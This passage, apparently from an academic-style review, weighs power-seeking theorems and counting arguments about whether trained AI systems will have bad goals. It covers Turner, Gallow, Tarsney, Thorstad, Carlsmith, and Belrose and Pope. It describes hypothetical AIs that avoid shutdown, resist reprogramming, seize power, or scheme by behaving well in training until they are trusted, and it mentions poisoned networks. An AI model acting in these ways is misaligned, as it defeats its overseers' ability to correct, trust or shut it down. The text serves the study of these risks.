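"At least half" is a weak guarantee, but more copies make it stronger. In the robot's case, each reward function that favours being off has three partners, one for each room, so at least three quarters of every orbit favour turning right. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli prove the same bound for a small world from the earlier paper, where an agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. Between them, the rooms have three states where the agent could stay forever. If it maximizes its long-run average reward, at least three quarters of every orbit favour avoiding shutdown. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that in Pac-Man, which has vastly more states, perhaps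 only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

The 2022 paper also extends the result to agents that don't act optimally. The extended result requires only that the decision-maker is "retargetable", meaning that changing some parameter, such as its reward function, can redirect it towards many different outcomes. For example, a robot that learns to go to whichever room its trainers reward is retargetable. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot that always takes the nearest door, whatever its reward. Turner and Tadepalli apply the idea to policies that an AI might learn in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

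In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a longer work that includes both papers, Turner explains these tendencies by symmetries in the graph of possible moves, without assuming that machines have human motives. This improves on the informal argument. But the theorems count reward functions, and treating that count as a probability requires choosing a measure under which every rearrangement of the rewards is equally likely. In a 2023 note on *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his post about the first paper, Turner calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gives an unrealistic picture of what rewards do in training.

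### What the goals are about

The theorems so far concern rewards for states. Turner showed in later posts that the result can change completely if goals are about something other than states.

Suppose an agent has three buttons, each of which flips one of three pixels on a screen. Before it starts, it can break the screen, which then shows only static. Either way, it presses a button four times. Each outcome that the goal distinguishes gets an independent random score.

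| What the goal is about | Outcomes with a broken screen | Outcomes with a working screen | Share of goals that favour a working screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final picture | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| The sequence of pictures | 1 | 81 | 98.8% |
| The sequence of pictures and button presses | 81 | 81 | 50% |

Pressing one of three buttons four times gives $3^4 = 81$ possible sequences. On a working screen, each produces a different sequence of pictures, but only four final pictures are possible, because four flips always leave an even number of pixels changed. On a broken screen, all 81 sequences of presses look the same. But if the goal depends on the presses themselves, the agent has as many outcomes to choose from with a broken screen as with a working one, and the tendency to keep the screen working disappears.

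Some of Turner's readers thought that goals about whole histories of actions and observations are too broad a class to be interesting. Any behaviour is ideal for some goal of this kind. For example, a robot that twitches forever perfectly satisfies the goal of twitching in exactly that way. This is a good reason not to treat all such goals as realistic, but excluding every goal about actions would go too far. Many people want to avoid lying, which is a goal about what they do and not only about the state of the world afterwards.

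One critic pointed out that the way we describe states can have the same effect. If we add a log of past actions to the description of each state, every option can lead to the same number of further states. All states then have equal power, although the world the agent acts on hasn't changed. So the number of options an agent has depends on how we describe states as well as on its surroundings.

Another commenter used suicide chess, in which the player who gets checkmated wins, to illustrate what is right about the original theorems. The first half of a game looks much like ordinary chess, even though the aim is the opposite, because a player needs a dominant position before they can force the opponent to do anything. Different goals about how a game ends can therefore require the same means. A player who cared only about how each move looked when they made it would have no reason to build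 up a position.

Goals about conduct can also include a dislike of power itself. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it, so agents might still favour power on balance. This argument works if an agent's feelings about its conduct are added to its preferences about outcomes, but not in the bottom row of the table, where every combination of presses and pictures has its own independent score and nothing makes agents favour power overall.

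### Gallow's three biases

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), accepts for the sake of argument that an AI's desires are random and asks which of its choices we could then predict. His imaginary superintelligence, Sia, gives a score to every way the world could be. He puts three conditions on the probabilities of these scores:

- Every possible world has the same expected score.
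- A world's score is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it.
- Learning Sia's scores for some worlds tells us nothing about its scores for others.

In Gallow's main model, a description of a world includes what Sia did, so Sia can care about its own actions. For instance, if it mostly wants to calculate the digits of π, it might not want to interrupt that work to disempower humanity.

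Gallow proves that for any two actions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. But when there are three or more actions, some can be more likely than others to be the one Sia most prefers, and he finds three biases.

**Leaving less to chance.** Suppose that the scores of all worlds follow the same bell curve. An action that leads to one known world has that world's score. An action that could lead to any of several worlds is worth an average of their scores, and averages tend to be less extreme. Gallow shows that the spread of an action's value is proportional to

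$$\lVert P_A \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2},$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that action $A$ leads to world $W$. This number is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds, and 0.5 for an even chance of four worlds. If these are Sia's three options, it picks the certain outcome with a probability of 38%, the coin toss with 33% and the four-way gamble with 29%. The certain outcome is also the most likely to be the worst option.

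Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose between prizes $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will make it choose $a$. The possible results are that it keeps its desires and gets $a$, keeps them and gets $b$, or changes them and gets $a$. If the scores Sia gives these three results are independent and follow the same distribution, each result has a 1/3 chance of scoring highest. Sia keeps its desires in two of the three, so it keeps them with probability 2/3.

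Suppose a machine offers Sia a different prize each day for ten days. Sia can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait. The first prize has a 10% chance of being the best of the ten, so there is a 90% chance that Sia waits on the first day and keeps the other nine choices open. The robot at the junction faced the same kind of choice, with three rooms in place of the nine remaining prizes.

A bias towards options that may lead to further choices can make an agent risk death. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1 in 6 chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. A random goal is as likely to favour death as any other outcome, and many plans begin with a round of roulette while only one begins with the safe option. If Sia commits to a complete plan at the start, it will therefore probably play.

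Gallow therefore thinks that the biases only weakly support a forecast of catastrophe. A future without people might be more predictable, but attacking them might leave more to chance than leaving them alone, because the outcome would depend on how they reacted. A future without people might also contain fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us. Sia's wish to preserve its desires might lead it to resist being reprogrammed, but people could help it satisfy those desires as well as threaten them. Even if a bias makes a choice more likely, the choice may still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

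### Similar worlds and similar scores

When Gallow posted a draft online, one commenter objected that comparing complete plans doesn't show what Sia's best plan will look like. Imagine two plans with a million steps each. One makes a million small changes to the world, while the other first develops a technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Sia may well be equally likely to prefer either, but its best plan could still begin with the technology for nearly every goal it might have.

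Gallow replied that there are two opposing biases. More plans may begin with the technology, but their results may also be harder to predict, and he had no idea which bias was stronger. The commenter answered that we can design a case in which neither bias applies.

Other commenters objected to Gallow's third condition, which treats the scores of two worlds as completely unrelated even if the worlds differ by only one grain of sand. They thought similar worlds should get similar scores. A simple case shows why this matters for power.

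A robot stands on a long straight road. It can build a vehicle or rest, and will then make nine moves, each to the left or right. Each move covers 1 metre on foot or 10 metres in the vehicle. The robot cares only about where it stops. On foot, it can stop at any of ten points between 9 metres left and 9 metres right of the start. In the vehicle, it can also stop at any of ten points, spread between 90 metres left and 90 metres right. If every point has its own independent random score, the best point is equally likely to be in either group, so the robot builds the vehicle half the time. By this measure, the vehicle is no use to a robot with a random goal.

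Now suppose the road consists of ten 20-metre stretches, each with an independent score, and that all points within a stretch are equally good. The robot can reach only the two stretches next to the start on foot, but all ten in the vehicle. The vehicle therefore lets it reach a better stretch for 80% of random goals and makes no difference for the other 20%, so a random goal never gives the robot a reason to prefer walking.

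The robot has the same abilities in both calculations, and both use random goals. The value of an extra ability depends on whether it leads to differences the agent cares about. The commenters' objection therefore counts against Gallow's conclusion that technology and resources are not generally useful to random agents. It doesn't establish the opposite, since nobody knows which worlds an alien mind would consider similar. Gallow said he had chosen the most natural distribution he could find and invited critics to propose a better one.

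### Tarsney's mixed verdict

Tarsney assumes less than Gallow about how goals arise. His agent faces a decision tree in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. It maximizes expected utility over a finite number of final outcomes. He calls a utility function randomly generated if its probability distribution is **symmetric** (it treats all outcomes alike), **regular** (every assignment of utilities is possible) and **almost surely non-uniform** (the probability that all outcomes have equal utility is zero).

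Tarsney doesn't require the scores to be independent. But symmetry still rules out treating some pairs of outcomes as more alike than others, so the road example is a problem for his model too.

He measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) it can choose between. He compares two positions in a tree in four ways, and proves what a random agent would do if it had to choose between the positions.

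| How the stronger position compares with the weaker one | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It offers all the same lotteries and some others | Chooses it more often than not |
| It extends the available lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly chooses it |
| It offers a relabelled copy of the same lotteries and some others | Chooses it at least half the time |
| It extends a relabelled copy in every direction | Chooses it more often than not |

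Extra money, for example, increases an agent's power if it improves the agent's chances whatever its goal is. The agent would then accept at least a small risk to get the money. Survival usually increases power too, because a living agent could normally get much the same outcome as a dead one by doing nothing, and it still has the option to act.

The third row shows that an agent isn't always more likely to choose the action that leads to more options. Suppose going up gives an agent a 1/2 chance of outcome A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. Going down lets it choose between two lotteries over A, B and C, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Both lotteries make B more likely and A less likely than going up does. An agent therefore goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A, and the two preferences are equally likely.

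Tarsney also proves that no ranking of *all* possible positions can predict what random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the other nine at 1/12 each. An agent that likes every outcome except one can guarantee a utility of 1 by ruling that one out, but its expected utility in the other position is only 11/12. An agent that likes only one outcome can expect 1/4 by making it more likely, but only 1/9 by ruling out another. Which position is more powerful depends on whether agents are easy or hard to please, and symmetry doesn't determine which they are.

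Tarsney doubts that the usefulness of power will help much in predicting what agents do, because most real choices open some possibilities and close others. The exception is an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than that, whatever the agent's goal, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

Whether an agent would risk trying to seize absolute power depends on what it can expect if it doesn't try. Suppose there are 99 possible outcomes with independent random utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best has an expected utility of 0.99 and the worst 0.01. If the agent does nothing, all 99 outcomes are equally likely, so its expected utility is about 0.5. If it tries to seize absolute power, it gets the best outcome by succeeding and the worst by failing. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success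 is above 50%. But if the agent could already expect 0.9 by doing nothing, it would need a chance of about 91%. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future work because they require a more definite distribution than ignorance can justify.

### Useful power and enough power

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and in its 2026 successor, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

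1. Power would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents are likely to seek power.
3. They are likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Arguments for catastrophe depend on the third claim, and the first doesn't imply even the second. Gallow remarks that being a billionaire would help him with his projects, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. He gives a similar example of an AI that only wants to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Being more intelligent might help it on the way to the shop, but becoming so first would delay the milk.

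The philosopher Nate Sharadin, one of the sceptics Tarsney cites, argues that the discussion needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On one common view, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely, but whether it does depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of getting the milk in time if it does nothing, 60% if it improves its route-planning first, and 95% if it leaves at once. Improving its planning promotes the goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with leaving at once. Sharadin considers this probabilistic view and a rival on which an action promotes a goal by fitting it, and concludes that neither supports the frightening version of instrumental convergence. The milk example shows at least that even if "power promotes most goals" is true, we can't infer from it what an agent will do.

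Thorstad's objection to the step from the second claim to the third is about degree. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people are like this, but they hold back because they care about something besides the money, and an agent with an indifferent goal has no such reason to hold back. In the model of regions, an agent that gave no weight to people took their resources for any gain at all. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who infers catastrophe from the usefulness of power alone, but it has less force against someone who has an independent reason to think that the AI won't care about people.

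He also points out that Turner and colleagues don't prove what the argument needs. Their theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, and they only conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Avoiding shutdown matters mainly as an answer to people who say we could switch off a dangerous AI, and it doesn't show that the AI would be dangerous. Power in their sense is a good position for achieving one's goals, whatever they are, so an agent that wants to save the whales would seek it too.

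One agent's power does not always come at another's expense. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would agree to any toppings another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way.

In one objection, Thorstad changes the small world in which most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem, most reward functions favour going there. By the same reasoning, developers could make AIs safe simply by telling them about Dreamland.

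A defender could reply that an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and treat them as one. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but rightly notes that it abandons the method of counting states. The example of the vehicle on the road illustrates the same point. Still, the reply gives us no reason to expect agents to accept shutdown. If Dreamland counts as a single state and the world outside contains many differences that an agent might care about, most random goals will still lead the agent outside. But we can no longer count the options from a diagram without knowing what the agent cares about.

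His last objection is that counting swaps doesn't show how likely an agent is to have harmful values. Suppose you could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and you value these at 1, -100, -150 and -500. In 18 of the 24 ways to rearrange these values, you would commit a crime. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share, but it wouldn't make you more likely to commit one, and you aren't lucky to have one of the few harmless arrangements. Your values came from your upbringing and your capacity to learn, not from a random shuffle. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the same may be true of a superintelligence with an imperfect but real ability to learn values. The theorems can't settle this because they don't model how an agent learns what to value.

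## Whether training picks goals at random

Developers start with a neural network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what it does, are random. They then use gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters to reduce the network's errors on its training tasks. This process doesn't draw a goal from a list, so premise 4 is false if taken literally. Its defenders need the weaker claim that training rules out many goals but leaves so many others that the result is still much like a random draw.

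### What training can rule out

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, makes this claim more precise. Let $P(g)$ be the initial share of goal $g$, meaning how readily a network of this kind would come to have $g$ if training didn't favour any goal. Let $P(T \mid g)$ be the probability that an AI with goal $g$ would behave as its trainers want throughout the training $T$. The goal's share after training is then

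$$P(g \mid T) = \frac{P(g)\,P(T \mid g)}{\sum_h P(h)\,P(T \mid h)},$$

where the sum covers every candidate goal $h$. In words, a goal's final share is proportional to its initial share times how well it fits the training.

Informative tests make it easy to pick out one goal from a million. Suppose there are a million candidate goals, all equally likely at first, and the developers want one of them. In each test, the AI must choose between two actions, and each rival goal has an independent 50% chance of requiring the same action as the intended goal, so a test rules out about half of the remaining rivals. Since $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, 20 tests are enough in principle to single out one goal. On average, 0.95 rivals survive 20 tests, and a random choice among the surviving goals is the intended one about 64% of the time. After 30 tests, that rises to 99.95%.

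Suppose that 1,000 of the rivals call for the same behaviour as the intended goal in every situation the trainers can arrange. Even a billion tests would rule out none of them, so if all the goals start with equal shares, the intended goal's share never rises above 1 in 1,001. Training doesn't change the ratio between the shares of two goals that fit it equally well. If the intended goal began with 10,000 times the share of each of these rivals, it would end with 10,000/11,000, or 91%.

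Better tests can expose some rival goals. When researchers moved the coin in a few levels of a video game, a system that had learned to run to the right began to fetch the coin instead. The weaker form of premise 4 depends on how many rival goals no test can expose and on their initial shares.

In the discussion under *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), the defender of counting arguments who proposed the billion-dollar bet put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at 1 in $10^{9999}$. He guessed that training might raise it to about 50%. He said these were the first numbers that came into his head, but they illustrate how little we may learn about the final odds from the initial count.

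### Motives that fit the same training

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagine an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI may come to care about red barns, but it may instead like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. They think it would most likely end up with a mixture of preferences. All of these lead to a red barn for now, but a much cleverer AI could find ways to get bright colours or approving looks without a barn.

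They also compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it didn't make people want descendants above all else. It gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which helped them survive when food was scarce and now leads them to buy ice cream. Our ancestors had no ice cream, so selection never acted on how people respond to it.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that evolution can adjust only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. A human genome holds about 6 billion bits and a brain has about 100 trillion connections, so evolution had to leave most of the detail to experience. Barnett and his co-authors consider human learning a better comparison. For example, someone who grows up where everybody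 condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

Evolution offers less precise control than gradient descent, so comparing training to evolution probably exaggerates how far training will miss its intended goal. But fine control over the parameters helps only if different goals lead to different errors in training. Gradient descent changes a parameter when the change reduces errors. If an AI that wants approving looks makes exactly the same errors as one that wants red barns, nothing in the training pushes it from one goal to the other.

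The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a similar problem for natural selection. If the small black dots around a frog are all flies, a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies, so selection can't favour either aim. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope answer that frogs have no inner aim that precise, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. That may be enough for a frog in a pond, but experimenters can get frogs to snap at dark spots that aren't flies, and a powerful AI would probably meet situations unlike its training, including some it created itself.

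Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of holding a theory that no evidence could refute. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness tells us very little about what it wants, because many goals could lead it to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. One could even say that most of the goals that could lead someone to share cookies aren't generous, but nobody takes this suspicion seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

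When a colleague brings in cookies, generosity and an intent to poison explain the act about equally well, so our conclusion depends on how likely we thought each motive was beforehand. We know from long experience that few colleagues are poisoners, but we have no such experience of powerful AIs. The comparison therefore assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is how likely good and bad goals are before we observe an AI's behavior.

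Commenters on the essay defended arguments that nobody can test yet. They said that human aims diverged from reproduction only once people were capable enough, so weaker AIs might not show the problem at all. That is a fair reply, but if a theory would fit anything we saw in present systems equally well, what we see there can't count in its favour either.

### Rivals that pass every test on purpose

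Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines goals that would survive any amount of testing. Carlsmith defines a "schemer" as an AI that performs well in training largely as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Suppose an AI wants paperclips and understands that it is in training. If it misbehaves, its trainers will change it and it will make fewer paperclips, so it does what they want until they trust it. An AI that wanted staples or tulips would have the same reason to behave well.

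Carlsmith's "strict" counting argument starts from the observation that an AI that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond its current task. In that sense, more of the possible AIs that do well are schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

Carlsmith finds a "hazy" version of the counting argument more convincing. It seems that an AI could become a schemer in many ways and still do well in training. Unless someone can explain why training would avoid all of them, the possibility of scheming deserves substantial weight. He admits that this argument isn't especially principled.

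He is far from certain on either version. He gives about a 25% chance that a somewhat better-than-human AI would scheme, if it coherently pursues goals, understands its situation, and has had standard training on varied, lengthy real-world tasks.

Scheming supports premise 4 because it makes $P(T \mid g)$ close to 1 for a huge range of goals, so training gives hardly any evidence about which of them an AI has. But this applies only to an AI that already understands its situation well enough to scheme. No network does when training begins, so early training still favours some goals over others. Carlsmith also discusses a story that takes this into account, in which an AI picks up a proxy goal early on, such as getting approving looks, and later becomes clever enough to protect that goal by behaving well. This story depends mainly on the order in which the AI learns things, and much less on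 a count of goals.

### The same reasoning applied to addition

Belrose and Pope answer Carlsmith with a parody. A network "overfits" if it learns its training examples but does badly on new ones. A network must give specific answers to do well on new examples, whereas an overfitting network can give any answers to them. In that sense, more of the possible networks overfit, so by the parody's reasoning we should expect training to produce one that overfits, other things being equal.

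They work this out for a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so there are $19{,}999^{100{,}000{,}000}$ ways to assign an answer to every pair. The training set contained 992 problems, and about $10^{430{,}096{,}561}$ of the assignments get all of them right. Only about 1 in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ of these also gets at least half of the other problems right. By this count, the network had almost no chance of learning to add, but it did generalize to new problems.

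Networks can also fit their training data without generalizing. Researchers have made "poisoned" networks by rewarding them for right answers on the training examples and wrong answers on certain others. In one experiment, such networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored less than 53% on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. Networks that overfit badly therefore exist, often with parameters close to those of networks that generalize well, but gradient descent doesn't normally find them.

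Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities is not a valid way to predict what training will produce, and put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1%. The parody refutes the strict argument as a general rule of inference, but it doesn't by itself justify a figure as low as 0.1%, because a bad argument can still have a true conclusion.

Turner, who proved the power-seeking theorems, endorses the parody in a memo inspired by a draft of their essay, and says that two of his own papers made irrelevant counting arguments. He thinks a repaired argument would have to estimate how much of the space of parameter settings leads to scheming, which is much harder than counting the functions that do.

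Turner doesn't claim that alignment is easy. His memo concerns AIs that learn from large amounts of text and then receive light training on human feedback. It doesn't cover AIs that developers deliberately train as autonomous agents, and he still worries about people turning AIs into agents and giving them large projects. That is a big exception, since many developers now want to build such agents.

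### Large spaces and small steps

Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to creationist arguments about proteins, and finds the same mistake in other fields. In computer science, the "No Free Lunch" theorems prove that any two optimization methods do equally well on average across all possible problems. Some methods are still far better in practice, because the problems people want to solve resemble one another. In 2024, a group of researchers argued that no machine can learn human-like intelligence from data, noting that even a 15-minute conversation has about $10^{270}$ possible situations. Nearly all of these are nonsense that a working system would never evaluate.

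Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however people train it. Gyges argues that the phrase makes sense only if they mistakenly imagine training as a random draw from an enormous space of possible goals. Someone considering the errors developers might make would have to allow some chance that the developers get it right.

The comparison with proteins fails in the barn example. Evolution can improve a protein in small steps because organisms with a slightly better version leave slightly more offspring. Training also gives feedback on every small change in behaviour, but none on differences between goals that lead to the same behaviour.

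Developers can study the earlier systems they build on, so Gyges expects a sudden, serious failure only if they misjudge how large a step they have taken or how well they understand their existing systems. Both mistakes are possible, and Gyges accepts that careless developers could cause a catastrophe.

### Where Bob had dinner

Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope with an analogy. Bob went to a restaurant in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. If we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food. We then learn that the city also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and that Bob spent some of his free time last week playing golf. Counting venues would have led us to guess the cinema, but Carlsmith doubts that this error should much change our estimate about the meal.

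A calculation suggests that it should change them somewhat. Suppose we start with two equally likely theories. On one, Bob picks venues at random, so golf has a 9% chance and a Chinese meal a 91% chance. On the other, he follows tastes we know nothing about, and each kind of venue has a chance of one third. The overall probability of a Chinese meal is 62%. Since golf is more likely if Bob follows his tastes, learning about it lowers the probability of a Chinese meal to 46%. If he ignored the numbers on a hundred more outings, the probability would approach 33%, but it would never get near 0.1%. (Giving each kind of venue a chance of one third is itself a choice of measure, so the exact figures don't matter.)

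The success of neural networks is more like the hundred outings than the single game of golf, so it gives us a very good reason to stop counting functions. But it doesn't tell us whether training disfavours schemers. To show that it does, someone would have to identify what makes gradient descent favour networks that generalize, and show that schemers lack it. Carlsmith points out that a schemer differs from an overfitting network because it pursues the same goal during and after training. The usual explanation for generalization is that training favours simplicity, and a schemer's goal can be very simple.

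Belrose and Pope do offer some relevant evidence. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. Scheming also seems to need chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to fit into a network that works like a collection of shallower ones. Carlsmith agrees that the extra reasoning a schemer needs probably matters more than the simplicity of its goal. But nobody has measured how strong these effects are, and an AI that writes out its reasoning before it answers doesn't have to fit the whole chain into one pass through the network.

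### Counting settings instead of functions

Other defenders say the parody counts the wrong things. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger agrees that counting functions isn't valid, but says his own counting arguments have always been about programs or parameter settings.

Suppose a network has 20 on/off switches as its parameters. A simple function that fits the data needs only five switches in particular positions, so the other 15 can be in any of $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ combinations. A thousand complicated functions also fit the data, but each needs all 20 switches in one exact combination. The simple function is only one of the 1,001 functions that fit, but it accounts for 32,768 of the 33,768 switch settings that fit, or 97%. As long as the simple function is the one that generalizes, a count of settings correctly predicts that the network will probably generalize.

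This is the coin-tossing argument for weighting programs by length, applied to networks. Gyges notes that the No Free Lunch theorems no longer hold under such a weighting. Someone who counts settings can therefore accept everything Belrose and Pope say about overfitting and still expect bad goals.

One commenter on their essay argues that a program that reads its goal from whatever is in the next part of the computer's memory is shorter than a program that specifies helpfulness as its goal. The shorter program could end up with any goal, such as aardvarks or abacuses. The commenter also argues that if an AI can scheme, every goal is compatible with good performance in training, so nothing would stop these goals from surviving.

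Another commenter asked what counting adds if we already weight goals by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong. Yet a 60% chance of heads makes these tosses about 560 million times as likely as a fair coin does, so a sensible person will guess close to 60%. This is a good answer when the evidence distinguishes between the possibilities, as the tosses do. But if two goals produce the same behaviour in training, only their initial shares can make one more likely than the other.

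Turner's objection to Hubinger is more practical. Hubinger accepts that nobody understands the space of parameter settings well enough to make these arguments effectively. Turner infers that nobody has done the count that such an argument would depend on.

### Networks drawn at random

Researchers have begun to measure which networks are common. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form of gradient descent, to train between 10,000 and a million networks in each experiment from random starting points, and counted how often each function appeared. Their results suggest that training tends to find functions roughly in proportion to how often they appear among random networks that fit the data, although they estimated the latter frequency using an approximation for infinitely wide networks.

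*Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang et al., 2023) tested this idea with a method called "guess and check", which draws a network's parameters at random until the network classifies every training example correctly. The chance of finding a particular kind of solution this way depends only on how common it is among the parameter settings that fit the training data. With small training sets, the resulting networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained with gradient descent.

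Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that this comparison was unfair to gradient descent. In one experiment, networks had to tell handwritten 0s from 7s after seeing only 16 examples. With the starting values that Chiang and colleagues used, gradient descent scored 83.6% on new images, and networks with randomly guessed parameters scored 82.8%. But those starting values made the networks' outputs so large that gradient descent practically stopped as soon as it had fitted the examples. With standard starting values, gradient descent scored 96.3%, while the randomly guessed networks did no better than before.

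A function that fits the 16 examples and answers at random on everything else would score 50%. About 70% of the improvement from 50% to 96.3% therefore occurs without gradient descent, because the settings that fit the examples tend to generalize. Gradient descent adds the rest, so it doesn't choose among those settings uniformly at random. Even a perfect count of settings would have predicted the trained networks' scores poorly.

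The two methods also differ when the network changes size. Peleg and Hein found that making a network wider improved the results of gradient descent but hardly affected those of random drawing. Adding layers made random drawing worse, and gradient descent either got worse or stayed the same. The experiments covered only tasks with two categories and at most 32 training examples, because the time needed to find a suitable network by chance grows exponentially with the number of examples.

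Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove a result that doesn't depend on such small experiments. Suppose that a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could reproduce the true answers, and that we draw a larger network of width $W$ and depth $D$ uniformly from all the settings that fit $n$ training examples. With high probability, the larger network's error rate on new examples is then at most about

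$$\frac{wd \times WD}{n},$$

if we ignore constants and logarithmic factors. The larger network can contain the small one in an enormous number of ways, and most of its other parameters can vary without affecting the answers. The good settings therefore greatly outnumber the bad ones once there are enough examples. A version of the result holds even if an adversary corrupts some of the training answers. This is a counting argument in favour of generalization, though nobody could use such a random draw to train a real system.

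Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tried to measure how rare a trained network is. They took Pythia 31M, a small language model, and estimated the probability that its random starting values would already have produced a network that behaves almost identically. Their answer was about

$$\frac{1}{10^{360{,}000{,}000}}.$$

They compare this to correctly guessing a particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. But developers trained the model in the ordinary way. So the rarity of a network among all possible networks doesn't show that training will fail to find it. The relevant measure is how common it is compared with other networks that fit the training equally well.

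Scherlis and Belrose's method can make such comparisons, at least roughly. They trained one image classifier normally and poisoned another so that it did badly on certain images. The region of settings that produce the same behaviour was smaller for the poisoned network, and they could detect this without using the images it had learned to get wrong. They hope such methods will eventually help detect scheming. But they don't know how close their estimates are to the true values, and they doubt that real training samples networks strictly in proportion to volume.

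### From right answers to goals

These experiments test whether a network correctly answers new questions, usually of the same kind as those in its training. Both an AI that wants to help and a schemer would answer correctly. The experiments therefore explain why training can produce capable systems, but not which goals those systems are likely to have.

Weighting goals by simplicity could favour either a schemer or a helpful AI, depending on how many bits each takes to describe. Suppose that describing what users want takes 1,000 bits, while a schemer's goal takes only 100 bits but needs another 500 bits of machinery for scheming. The schemer's description is then 400 bits shorter, so the weighting favours it by a factor of $2^{400}$. If the machinery takes 1,000 bits instead, the helpful AI's description is 100 bits shorter, and the weighting favours it by a factor of $2^{100}$. Nobody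 knows the real figures, and an AI that can plan well may already have most of the machinery.

The calculation also assumes that an AI has a single goal that explains what it does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital system that asks a language model for many plans for an operation, estimates the risk that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its inner objective is to avoid lawsuits, but they don't expect it to blackmail the management into cancelling all surgery, however many plans it compares. They think it would pick a plan that merely exploits a flaw in the risk estimate, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever instead of operating. That would harm the patient but not threaten humanity. The example is convincing for a system that only ranks another model's suggestions, but less so for one that learns to make its own long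 plans.

The 1,000 bits for what users want may also be far too many, because language models already contain a good deal of information about what people want. If specifying a goal only means picking one of a million concepts the model has already learned, any of them takes about 20 bits, and helpfulness takes no more than paperclips. Training would easily rule out paperclips as the goal of an AI that doesn't scheme, but it would be much harder to rule out concepts such as "what users approve of" and "what the people who rate the answers will like". These take about as few bits as "what is good for users" and lead to the same behaviour in most training examples, so trainers can tell them apart only in situations where they conflict.

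## What goals trained AI systems turn out to have

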